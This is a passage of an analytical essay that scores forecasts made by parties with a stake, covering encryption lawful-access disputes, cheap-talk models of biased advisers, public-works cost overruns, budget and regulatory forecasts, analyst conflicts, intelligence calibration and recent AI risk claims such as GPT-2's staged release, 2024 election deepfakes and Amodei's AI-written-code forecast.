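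The 2015 forecast can be restated as a claim that attackers would take data from at least one police access system within ten years. Salt Typhoon makes that claim true, while Athens happened too early to count. If "could" means 30 percent, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent, because the cryptographers chose a cautious word for something that happened. "Will", read as 95 percent, would have scored 0.0025. If the claim is instead that attackers would first get in through a police access system, neither Athens nor Salt Typhoon is a clear example.

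### The law enforcement reply

Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, rejected the idea that nobody could build secure access. "I just don't buy it," he said in 2018, suggesting that a country that had landed a man on the moon could manage it. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, pairs this with Blaze's answer to the same comparison, that it was like expecting to put a man on the sun, but neither remark shows whether secure access can be built.

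A better argument for the police is that the known incidents involved old phone networks with poor security. Vodafone lacked the program that would have recorded the wiretaps, and American carriers had left known flaws unrepaired. A new system could avoid both mistakes. The software designer Ray Ozzie proposed one in 2018, although he had testified for BSA against export controls in 1993. Each phone would encrypt its own passcode so that only the manufacturer could decrypt it. Police would need the phone itself, a warrant and the manufacturer's help, and opening the phone would permanently disable it. The cryptographer Eran Tromer soon described a way to trick police into having the wrong phone's passcode decrypted. Ozzie's supporters could reasonably call this flaw repairable, but nobody has built the system at scale.

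Newer technology has failed as well. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed in 2016 that someone had changed a constant in the firewalls' random number generator, which would let whoever chose the new constant decrypt customers' traffic. Many cryptographers already suspected the NSA of weakening that generator. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that Chinese hackers had used one of its signing keys to read the email of American officials. Neither case involved a lawful access system, but both count against the assumption that a capable company can always protect a valuable secret.

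The police are right that a few failures can't prove every design unsafe. But a national mandate would involve many keyholders, and the chance that at least one fails is much higher than the chance that any particular one does. If 20 companies each had a 1 percent chance of a serious breach every year, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 87 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it would be about 18 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of the real rate, and much of the disagreement between Wray and the cryptographers depends on it.

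### Other data in place of messages

Encryption's defenders have argued since Clipper that police would not need the encrypted messages. Foley quotes a 1994 report for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, which found that communications intelligence was "now better than ever" despite advances in cryptography. The report's panel included both Dorothy Denning, who supported Clipper, and Whitfield Diffie, who opposed it.

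Abelson and colleagues supported the argument with an FBI forecast from 1992. The bureau's Advanced Telephony Unit had warned that within three years no more than 40 percent of criminal wiretaps would be intelligible, and that in the worst case all might be useless. Unlike the later warnings, this one had a number and a date, and it was badly wrong. By Freeh's own count, encryption frustrated only five FBI intercepts in 1995. The law Congress passed in 1994 to keep phone networks open to wiretaps can't explain the error, because carriers had until at least 1998 to comply.

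The cryptographers drew too strong a conclusion when they wrote in 2015 that the world "did not 'go dark'". Since then, wiretaps that police cannot decipher have risen to more than a quarter of the total. Industry claimed in the 1990s that police could get keys "through traditional means". Denning and Baugh found that this was mostly true of seized computers in 1997, but police now rarely get round the encryption they meet in a wiretap.

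Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, and Kenesa Ahmad made the fullest case in 2011 that police were entering a "golden age of surveillance," because they could now get location records, lists of a suspect's contacts, and large databases about people's lives. They asked whether an agency would exchange its current powers for those of 1990, when it could read almost every message but had little of this other data. Most agencies would probably refuse. But the FBI was comparing its powers with what it would have if it could get the new data and also read the messages, so police could be better off than in 1990 and still lose important evidence to encryption.

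In February 2016 Harvard's Berkman Center published *Don't Panic*, whose signatories included Matthew Olsen, a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center. It forecast that companies were unlikely to adopt end-to-end encryption everywhere, because many make money from reading users' data. WhatsApp finished encrypting all its users' messages two months later, and most popular chat platforms now have end-to-end encryption. The forecast was more accurate outside messaging. Email providers can still read most of what they store, and Apple's strongest encryption setting for online storage is optional.

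The Berkman Center's forecast that most metadata would remain unencrypted has the best support. Companies can still supply the connection logs and account details that officers most wanted in the Europol and Eurojust survey. Dutch police also traced users of encrypted phones through cell towers. The centre expected connected devices such as cameras and speakers to become another major source of evidence. Police have used them in individual cases, but there is no good count of how often the devices made up for messages they could not get.

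Some of the substitutes have proved less durable than Swire and Ahmad expected. Google used to keep a detailed location history for many of its users, and police could ask it which phones had been near a crime. In December 2023 Google announced that it would move this history onto users' phones. The move ended its ability to answer such requests from its central database. Phone companies still keep cell tower records, but these are usually less precise.

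Swire and Ahmad's forecast that new data would make up for lost messages is as hard to score as Freeh's, because they set no threshold for success. In the United States, the murder clearance rate fell by about three percentage points between 2014 and 2024. The forecast failed narrowly if police had to solve as large a share of murders as before, but it succeeded if a fall of up to five points is acceptable. The clearance rate also can't be used to separate the effects of encryption from those of the new data.

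Metadata is most useful when police already have a suspect, a victim or a phone to trace, and much less useful when nobody has reported a crime. Now that Meta can't scan private chats on Messenger, police could seldom use a list of who contacted whom to identify which conversations to investigate.

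## What other fields show about forecasters with a stake

The encryption dispute produced only a few dozen forecasts, many of them repetitions. That is too few to show how much a stake usually distorts a forecast. Economists have studied that question in theory since the 1980s. In fields such as transport, public budgets and share trading, researchers have also compared predictions by forecasters with a stake against outcomes, sometimes using hundreds of predictions.

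### An adviser who wants a higher answer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't. The adviser sends a message, and the decision-maker then acts. The choice of message doesn't directly affect the adviser's payoff, and nobody can check whether the message is true.

In the standard example, the truth is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The truth could be the severity of a threat, and the action could be how much protection to buy. The decision-maker wants the action to equal the truth, and the adviser wants it to be higher by b. Each loses the square of the gap between the action taken and the action they wanted.

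Suppose b is 0.1 and the decision-maker believes whatever number the adviser gives. An adviser who knows that the truth is 0.3 will report 0.4. A decision-maker who expects this will subtract 0.1, so the adviser will report 0.5, and so on. Exact numbers become useless, but the adviser can still say "low" or "high" and be believed. The dividing line, a, follows in four steps:

1. After "low", the decision-maker knows only that the truth is between 0 and a, and chooses the midpoint, a/2. After "high", the choice is (a + 1)/2.
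2. If the truth is exactly a, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, or the line would be somewhere else. The adviser wants a + b, so a + b must be halfway between the two actions.
3. The halfway point is (2a + 1)/4. Setting this equal to a + b gives a = 1/2 − 2b.
4. If b = 0.1, then a = 0.3.

We can check this with the two actions, 0.15 and 0.65. An adviser who knows that the truth is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. If b is 0.25, the line falls to zero, so the adviser always says "high" and the decision-maker learns nothing.

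A third message doesn't fit when b is 0.1. By the same reasoning, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here. The total length of three ranges would therefore be more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. A smaller bias leaves room for more messages.

| Adviser's bias (b) | Most messages that can carry information | Decision-maker's average squared error, compared with having no advice |
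|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | None | 100% |

Ignoring a moderately biased adviser is therefore a mistake. At b = 0.1, hearing just "high" or "low" removes 63 percent of the decision-maker's squared error. But "high" covers 70 percent of all cases and "low" only 30 percent, so an adviser who wants a high answer is much more precise when saying "low".

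The decision-maker in the model knows the size of the bias and allows for it, so the bias reduces the detail they receive but doesn't mislead them. A real audience may not know how large the bias is, and can then be misled as well.

### What makes biased advice more useful

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that a penalty for exaggeration can restore much of the lost detail. Suppose the penalty is k times the square of the exaggeration, and the scale has no upper limit. In one stable outcome, the adviser exaggerates by b/k every time. If b is 0.1 and k is 5, the exaggeration is always 0.02, and the decision-maker can subtract it. If the scale has a top, advisers run out of room to exaggerate near it, and the most serious cases all get the same report.

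The risk of looking incompetent is a less effective penalty. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional Advice*, studied experts who have no preferred answer but want a reputation for skill. Here too, an expert can credibly send at most two messages, which can convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly. If everyone is already nearly certain of the answer, the expert conveys nothing.

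Listeners can learn more from evidence they can check. In models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, an adviser can withhold evidence but can't fake it. An adviser who wants listeners to settle on a high number, and can prove that the true one is 0.9, will do so. Listeners then assume that a silent adviser has less than 0.9, which gives an adviser with 0.8 a reason to speak, and so on down the scale. But listeners can draw conclusions from silence only if they know that the evidence exists, and the FBI may never have counted the wiretaps its agents decided not to request.

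A second adviser with the opposite bias also helps. If the second adviser wants the answer to be 0.1 lower, then in one stable outcome the first says "low" only when the truth is below 0.2, and the second says "high" only when it is above 0.8. When the first says "high" and the second says "low", the decision-maker chooses 0.5. The average squared error is 23 percent of its no-advice level, compared with 37 percent with the first adviser alone. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that adding a second adviser who leans the same way as the first brings no such gain.

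Both concessions in that example are statements against interest, claims that would hurt their maker's interests if believed. Their value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a statement is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose an agency warns of a danger 95 percent of the time when it is real and 80 percent of the time when it isn't, and otherwise offers reassurance. A warning has a ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so a listener who thought the danger was 20 percent likely should raise that estimate to only 23 percent. A reassurance has a ratio of 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, and should lower the same estimate to 6 percent.

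An adviser may concede a small point to win trust on a larger one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines a listener who is unsure of an adviser's motives. Even a hostile adviser may tell the truth for a time to build a reputation, then lie when there is more to gain. For example, an adviser might gain 1 by lying about a minor matter now, or 10 by lying about a major one next year, but lying now would ruin the credibility needed for the later lie. If the major matter has an 80 percent chance of arising, waiting has an expected gain of 8, so the adviser tells the truth now.

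A good record on small questions is therefore weaker evidence about a large one than it seems. Suppose half of all advisers are hostile. If hostile advisers always tell the truth about small matters, ten accurate forecasts leave the chance that an adviser is hostile at 50 percent. If they lie about one small matter in ten, the same ten forecasts lower it to about 26 percent.

Concern for reputation can also lead otherwise honest advisers to misstate their views. In *Political Correctness*, the economist Stephen Morris gives the example of a social scientist who opposes affirmative action but recommends it for fear of seeming racist. Listeners who understand this fear will discount the same recommendation from a colleague who believes in it. A listener should check whether a statement against interest serves some other interest, such as looking fair-minded, before giving it extra weight.

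### Costs and deficits that came out higher than forecast

Promoters of roads and railways usually estimate the cost while they are asking for approval, so a low figure helps them. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. They compared the estimate at the time of the decision to build with the final construction cost, adjusted for inflation. The final cost was higher than the estimate in 86 percent of projects, and 28 percent higher on average across the whole sample. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads.

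Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the best explanation was lying. They argued that honest forecasters would have overestimated about as often as they underestimated and would have improved over 70 years, but they found no improvement. They also cited interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which American transit planners admitted that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. The planners had nothing obvious to gain from saying so. But Wachs's sample was small, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledged that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

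Honest estimates can also come out too low if officials pick whichever option looks cheapest. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, describe this as a form of the "winner's curse". Suppose three routes would each cost $100 million, and planners make unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of $20 million. The lowest of the three estimates will average about $83 million. It will be too low seven times in eight (87.5 percent), because it is too high only if all three are. In this example, honest estimates produce almost exactly the share of underestimates that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found.

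The winner's curse doesn't explain why forecasters didn't start allowing for overruns after decades of them. But the evidence that they failed to learn is limited, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues knew the decision date for only 111 projects, and overruns vary so widely that a test on that many projects could miss a moderate improvement.

In a 2018 critique, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that many overruns come from changes made to a project after its approval. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had already discussed this in 2002, using the example of a Los Angeles light rail line whose cost rose when its builders added safer crossings and better pavements. They argued that promoters often leave out such items on purpose, knowing that somebody will have to add them later. By 2009 Flyvbjerg had co-written an article that treated sincere optimism, as well as deception, as a cause of overruns.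 He and Chantal Cantarelli found that Dutch rail projects overran by only about 11 percent on average, so large overruns are not inevitable.

Governments have a similar reason to forecast small deficits, because a favorable forecast lets them avoid raising taxes or cutting spending. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts of budget balances with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic by 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. For the United States and Britain, the three-year error was around 3 percent of GDP, roughly the size of their average deficit, so both governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear.

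The distortion was greater where governments had more to gain. Euro countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. For each percentage point that output was above trend, the optimistic bias in their three-year budget forecasts grew by about half a percent of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries that broke the limit forecast every year until the 2010 crisis that they would soon be back under it.

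Some of this was probably honest error. Frankel's European data end in 2009, so the forecasts made in 2006 look very inaccurate because of a financial crash few people predicted. Comparing official forecasts with those of forecasters who lack the stake avoids this problem. Frankel cites a study of Japan that found official growth forecasts made 16 months ahead were 0.7 percentage points too high and significantly less accurate than private ones.

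Chile was an exception to the general optimism. Its government underestimated growth a year ahead by 0.8 percentage points on average. Frankel credits the independent expert panels that have estimated the long-run trends behind the budget since 2000. But this is only one country, and its budget data go back to 1977, so the panels can't explain the whole record.

### Regulators who overestimated their own costs

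An agency that wants to introduce a rule has a reason to understate the rule's cost, and in 1998 the White House budget office reported that industry representatives and think tanks believed agencies did this. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared agencies' forecasts with later assessments of 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

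In their 1999 discussion paper, which covered 25 of these rules, Harrington and colleagues generally called a forecast accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was about as likely to overestimate as to underestimate the cost per unit of pollution removed, with three estimates too high, four too low and four accurate. Its estimates of total cost were too high mainly because the rules removed less pollution than it had expected. If a rule costs half as much as forecast because half the firms ignore it, the agency has overestimated the benefits too.

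New technology also made some rules cheaper to comply with. Analysts had expected the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power station smoke to capture 80 to 85 percent of the gas, but typical equipment captured about 95 percent. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting these emissions ran as high as $1,500 a ton, and companies later traded permits at around $150. That tenfold error favoured the industry's interest, although it is based on the highest of several industry estimates. A broader comparison from 1980 found a much smaller difference. The EPA overestimated spending on pollution control more often than it underestimated it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

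The agencies' errors come partly from the procedures they follow. Some environmental laws encourage them to estimate the maximum cost instead of the average. Courts also expect proof that firms can comply, which favours estimates based on known, expensive methods over cheaper ones that nobody has invented yet. Agencies often soften a rule shortly before issuing it, and Harrington and colleagues believed that many agencies did not update their cost estimates to match.

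A scorer should write down which direction an agency's stake favours before looking at the outcomes, for the same reason that resolution criteria should come first. Otherwise the scorer could explain any error afterwards by picking an interest that fits it, such as avoiding lawsuits, and the agency's interests would be useless for predicting its errors.

Harrington and colleagues also had a stake. The EPA partly funded their work, and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post there. The agency benefits if people believe its rules cost less than forecast. But they volunteered that many of the rules that cost less than forecast had also achieved less than forecast, which the agency would not have wanted to advertise.

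Later reviews mostly found overestimates too, but some of their averages are misleading. If an agency's estimates are double the real cost for half of its rules and half the real cost for the rest, the average ratio of estimate to real cost is 1.25, which looks like overestimation even though the agency underestimates just as often. The evidence is also thin. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, could draw on studies of only 13 significant EPA rules.

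### Analysts whose banks had the company as a client

Share recommendations allow a better test, because analysts with and without a stake assess the same kinds of company at the same time. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter helps with the sale, and the bank's analysts then publish advice on whether to buy the shares. Analysts who helped attract such business could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not.

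Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, followed 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 "buy" recommendations in the companies' first year, 112 from the lead underwriter and 102 from other firms. Over the next twelve months, the shares that underwriters recommended did 5.3 percent worse on average than shares in companies of similar size, while the shares that other firms recommended did 13.1 percent better.

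A bank with poor analysts could produce the same result, so Michaely and Womack also compared each bank's recommendations of clients with its recommendations of other companies. At 12 of the 14 main banks, the clients did worse than the other companies. If the client relationship made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3 percent of the time.

The timing of the recommendations also points to bias. In the month before a recommendation, shares recommended by underwriters had been falling, while those recommended by other firms had been rising. Underwriters may have been trying to support clients in trouble. All three "sell" recommendations in the sample came from firms that had not underwritten the shares.

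One innocent explanation for the pattern is that companies choose banks whose analysts already admire them. Such analysts would be sincere but still too optimistic. The result for investors would be the same, but a rule against paying analysts for underwriting business would not fix this optimism.

Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, argued that the conflict of interest was useful. Securities law makes it risky for a company to publish good news about its prospects, but its banker could pass on that news through a recommendation. If this were the main effect, however, the underwriters' recommendations should have done better than the others.

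Investors seem to have allowed for some of the bias. Underwriters' recommendations raised share prices by 2.7 percent over three days, compared with 4.4 percent for other recommendations, though that difference could be due to chance. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, used a broader measure of conflicts that included pressure to win future clients. They confirmed that analysts with larger conflicts gave more favourable ratings, but found that investors discounted those ratings properly. So analysts did shade their advice, but it is less certain that investors as a whole lost money by it.

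### Intelligence analysts who were too cautious

Official forecasters are not always alarmist. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that analysts in a Canadian government unit made between 2005 and 2011, each with a numerical probability. A typical forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months.

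The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of their forecasts. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, and anyone who had given every event the same probability would have scored at least 0.24. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on the questions that mattered most to policy makers.

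Mandel and Barnes left out about 20 percent of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, and the roughly 16 percent of all forecasts that used words such as "could" instead of a number. Putting each group back with middling values raised the score only to 0.090 and 0.097. The questions may have been easy, since most countries don't start a war in any given six months. But a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words and again found them accurate and underconfident. It found no sign that easy topics were the main reason.

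Barnes had directed the division that made the original forecasts, so he had a reason to hope for a good result. The unit was also unusual in using numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, and those that don't could well be less accurate.

Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite problem, overconfidence, when he tested about 2,000 national security officials. Statements they rated 90 percent likely to be true were true less than 60 percent of the time. The officials answered survey questions quickly and alone, whereas intelligence reports are reviewed by colleagues. That review may also explain the Canadian analysts' caution. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock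 warn that telling analysts to beware of overconfidence may only make them underconfident.

The Canadian analysts worked for a security institution, as Freeh and Comey did, but they were not asking for a new power. They wrote for officials who wanted to know what would happen, and their job required them to stay neutral about policy. The circumstances of a forecast therefore matter at least as much as the type of institution that made it. An FBI estimate written for internal planning could deserve much more trust than the bureau's testimony on a bill.

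### Telling bias from honest error and from caution

In the studies with the largest samples, the average distortion was noticeable but not enormous. Railways cost about 50 percent more than promised, and three-year budget forecasts were wrong by one or two percent of GDP. Some of the encryption figures, such as the FBI's count of locked phones, were much less accurate, but the FBI's error probably came mostly from bad counting.

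In transport, budgets and share recommendations, forecasters erred in the direction that suited their interests, but in regulation their errors mostly went against those interests. We can't use this three-in-four rate to estimate how often a stake predicts the direction of error in general, because researchers tend to study fields where they already suspect bias.

An average error in the direction that suits the forecaster is weak evidence by itself, as the three routes show. A better test compares forecasters with different stakes in the same question, as Michaely and Womack did. Where no neutral forecaster exists, a researcher can check whether the same forecaster's errors grow with the stake, as they did under the euro rules. Private statements also help. Wachs's interviews revealed planners' intentions, and Meta's internal warnings about encryption were closer to the later counts than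 the public warning from British police.

Sincere optimism can cause errors as large as any of these distortions. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that scientists leading medical trials put the chance of finishing on time at 72 percent on average, but only 13 percent of the trials finished on time. Their average Brier score on that question was 0.52, about twice as bad as always answering 50 percent. They presumably gained nothing by misleading the researchers who collected the predictions, so most of them probably believed what they said. Penalties for lying would not correct this kind of error, but showing forecasters their own past results might.

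Caution looks like bias when a forecaster gives only one number. Canada's government overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps because missing its balanced-budget target would have been more embarrassing than beating it. A regulator who publishes the maximum cost of a rule may be cautious in the same way, and an official may reasonably warn of an unlikely disaster if the precaution imposes little burden. Asking for a middle estimate as well as the worst case distinguishes caution from bias. Middle estimates that keep missing on the same side indicate bias, because those of a forecaster who is only cautious would be too high about as often as too low.

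Readers can correct for forecasters' errors if the errors are consistent. Mandel and Barnes showed that changing every 75 percent forecast to 90 percent, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale, would have cut the analysts' average calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Since 2003 the British Treasury has told departments to raise early cost estimates for public projects to allow for optimism. This kind of correction is more reliable for the analysts' forecasts than for promoters' estimates, because a promoter who expects officials to add 30 percent can start with a lower figure.

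## AI risk claims that can already be checked, by who made them

The most serious warnings about AI concern events that may be years away, if they happen at all. But since 2019, companies, officials and their critics have made smaller claims whose dates have passed. We can score these as we scored the encryption forecasts, reading "will" as a 95 percent probability and "could" as 30 percent.

### What each group gains and loses

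| Who makes the claim | Gains if people think AI is dangerous | Loses if people think AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Publicity for powerful products, and rules that may hold back rivals | Sales, and freedom to launch new models |
| Their staff | Influence over the company's decisions | Value of their shares, and possibly their jobs if they embarrass the company |
| Governments | New powers and larger budgets | Support from an industry they want to grow |
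| Safety nonprofits | Donations and attention | Little, unless the danger fails to appear |
| Academic critics of AI hype | Little | Their reputation for seeing through it |
| Firms that release open models | Little | Freedom to publish models they can't recall |

Some critics think that AI companies' warnings are advertisements, because a dangerous model must be a powerful one. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's main evidence for the warning was how much of the company's work its Claude models already did, which could also be used to advertise them.

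Warnings can also support policies that burden rivals. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he was worried to see the Chinese company DeepSeek go "toe to toe" with American firms, and called export controls on advanced chips the most important policy for national security. He may sincerely believe that, but the controls would also slow a competitor.

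People usually reply that a company would be foolish to advertise this way, because warnings invite regulation and frighten customers. Anthropic has had some of these problems. It keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to help it catch misuse, and admits that this has "real costs". In June 2026 the US government restricted two of its models, and the company had to switch them off for everyone.

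Both arguments are partly right, but they apply to different claims. A company loses little by warning about the whole industry and may impress investors, but it loses much more by admitting that its own product broke into somebody's computers.

### OpenAI's caution over GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave the reason as "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company listed fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses. It also said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" to withhold the model. Amodei co-wrote the announcement, which ended with a recruitment notice.

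MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) left open whether OpenAI was right, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, made the case for release because few people had argued it carefully.

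OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model that November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". If we restate the caution as a forecast that people would misuse GPT-2 on a large scale within a year, the forecast apparently failed. It scores 0.09 with OpenAI's cautious wording, or 0.90 if listeners heard "could" as "will".

That was not an entirely fair test of the warning. The full model was unavailable for most of the period, although two Brown University researchers published their own copy in August. OpenAI also judged its own forecast and acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, although nobody was known to be doing so.

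In August 2019 OpenAI made a broader forecast, that the problems of large models "are going to grow, rather than diminish, over time". The forecast had no date, but it has held up much better than the caution about GPT-2. Anyone who concluded in 2020 that OpenAI had raised a false alarm would have judged too early, like the journalists who judged the FBI's warnings by the wiretap counts for 2015.

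### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe short-term risk facing the world. It said AI was amplifying distorted information "that could destabilize societies". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quotes this warning and tests it against that year's elections.

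Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used an AI copy of it to speak to people. The other 39 included four financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each deceptive case. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or actors, were seven times as common as AI fakes in the American election.

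The best-known AI fake was a phone call in January 2024 in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The person who made the audio told reporters that it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. A voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. The consultant behind the call faced a $6 million fine.

These counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed, and they don't measure the effect on votes. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election and mentioned the improper use of artificial intelligence in its ruling, though the case was mainly about coordinated promotion on TikTok. Because the Forum said only "could", a supporter can count this as a success. If we restate the warning as a forecast that AI fakes would decide a national election in 2024, there is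 no good evidence that it came true.

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse". If this is treated as a 95 percent forecast for 2024, its Brier score is 0.0025. They assessed their own prediction, and a wave of effective fakes would have embarrassed them because they wrote a blog called AI Snake Oil. But they used someone else's database, and a German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period had only 133 entries.

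They made the bolder prediction that better technology would not make AI disinformation much more effective, because people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point among 3,160 people, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

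So AI can change the minds of people who disagree with it, which weakens the argument that only believers are open to persuasion. But neither study tested forged videos or voices, so neither is evidence that the 2024 warning was right. The AI persuaded people by arguing openly, and most of the warnings described something else.

### Amodei's forecast about AI-written code

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code".

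He didn't say whose code he meant. That October, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research charitably took him to mean Anthropic's. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent.

Amodei had meanwhile told an interviewer that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked him to confirm that he meant all the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported the first answer. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share of merged code written by Claude at more than 80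 percent as of May 2026. The Decoder reported over 90 percent in its headline but more than 80 percent in the article. The company's formal claim was more cautious than its staff's remarks, as Redwood had expected.

Outside Anthropic, the measured share of code written by AI depends heavily on the method. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) asked developers at more than 400 companies to estimate how much of their code AI wrote. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counted declared AI involvement in commits (saved changes) to 5,682 repositories behind widely used open-source software.

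| What the figure measures | Period | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic, Redwood's estimate | October 2025 | About 50% |
| Merged code at Anthropic, company figure | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| Developers' estimates, DX | First quarter of 2026 | 27.4% |
| Developers' estimates, DX | Second quarter of 2026 | 51.9% |
| Open-source commits that declare AI involvement | First half of 2026 | 4.13% |

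The open-source figure is a minimum, because many developers use AI without declaring it. DX sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, and the developers it surveyed may overstate their AI use if their managers want them to use it. Even so, no measure in the table reaches 90 percent by September 2025.

The six-month forecast therefore failed. It scores 0.90 if we read it as near-certain. Redwood thought Amodei's range implied a probability of about 65 percent, which gives a score of 0.42. Amodei said only that the twelve-month forecast "may" come true. That forecast failed for the software industry as a whole and probably for Anthropic too. It scores 0.09 if we read "may" as 30 percent.

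But Amodei got more right than these scores show. Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 percent within about fifteen months. A prediction of no change would have been much further off than his. He exaggerated the speed of a real trend, which suited Anthropic because it sells a coding tool.

Redwood's criticism of the forecast as hype is more credible because it goes against Redwood's own interest. Redwood thinks there is roughly a 20 percent chance that AI systems will take over the world within ten years, and faster progress would help it raise the alarm.

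The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of progress towards AI that can do research alone. Redwood guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. Anthropic says its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

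### Cyberattack warnings, step by step

Warnings about AI and cyberattacks combine several predictions, as the encryption warnings did: models will find flaws in software, attackers will use those models, more attacks will succeed, and serious damage will follow.

The prediction about finding flaws has come true. By mid-November 2026, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck credits AI for most of the increase. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it benefits from the surge, but the total is a public count.

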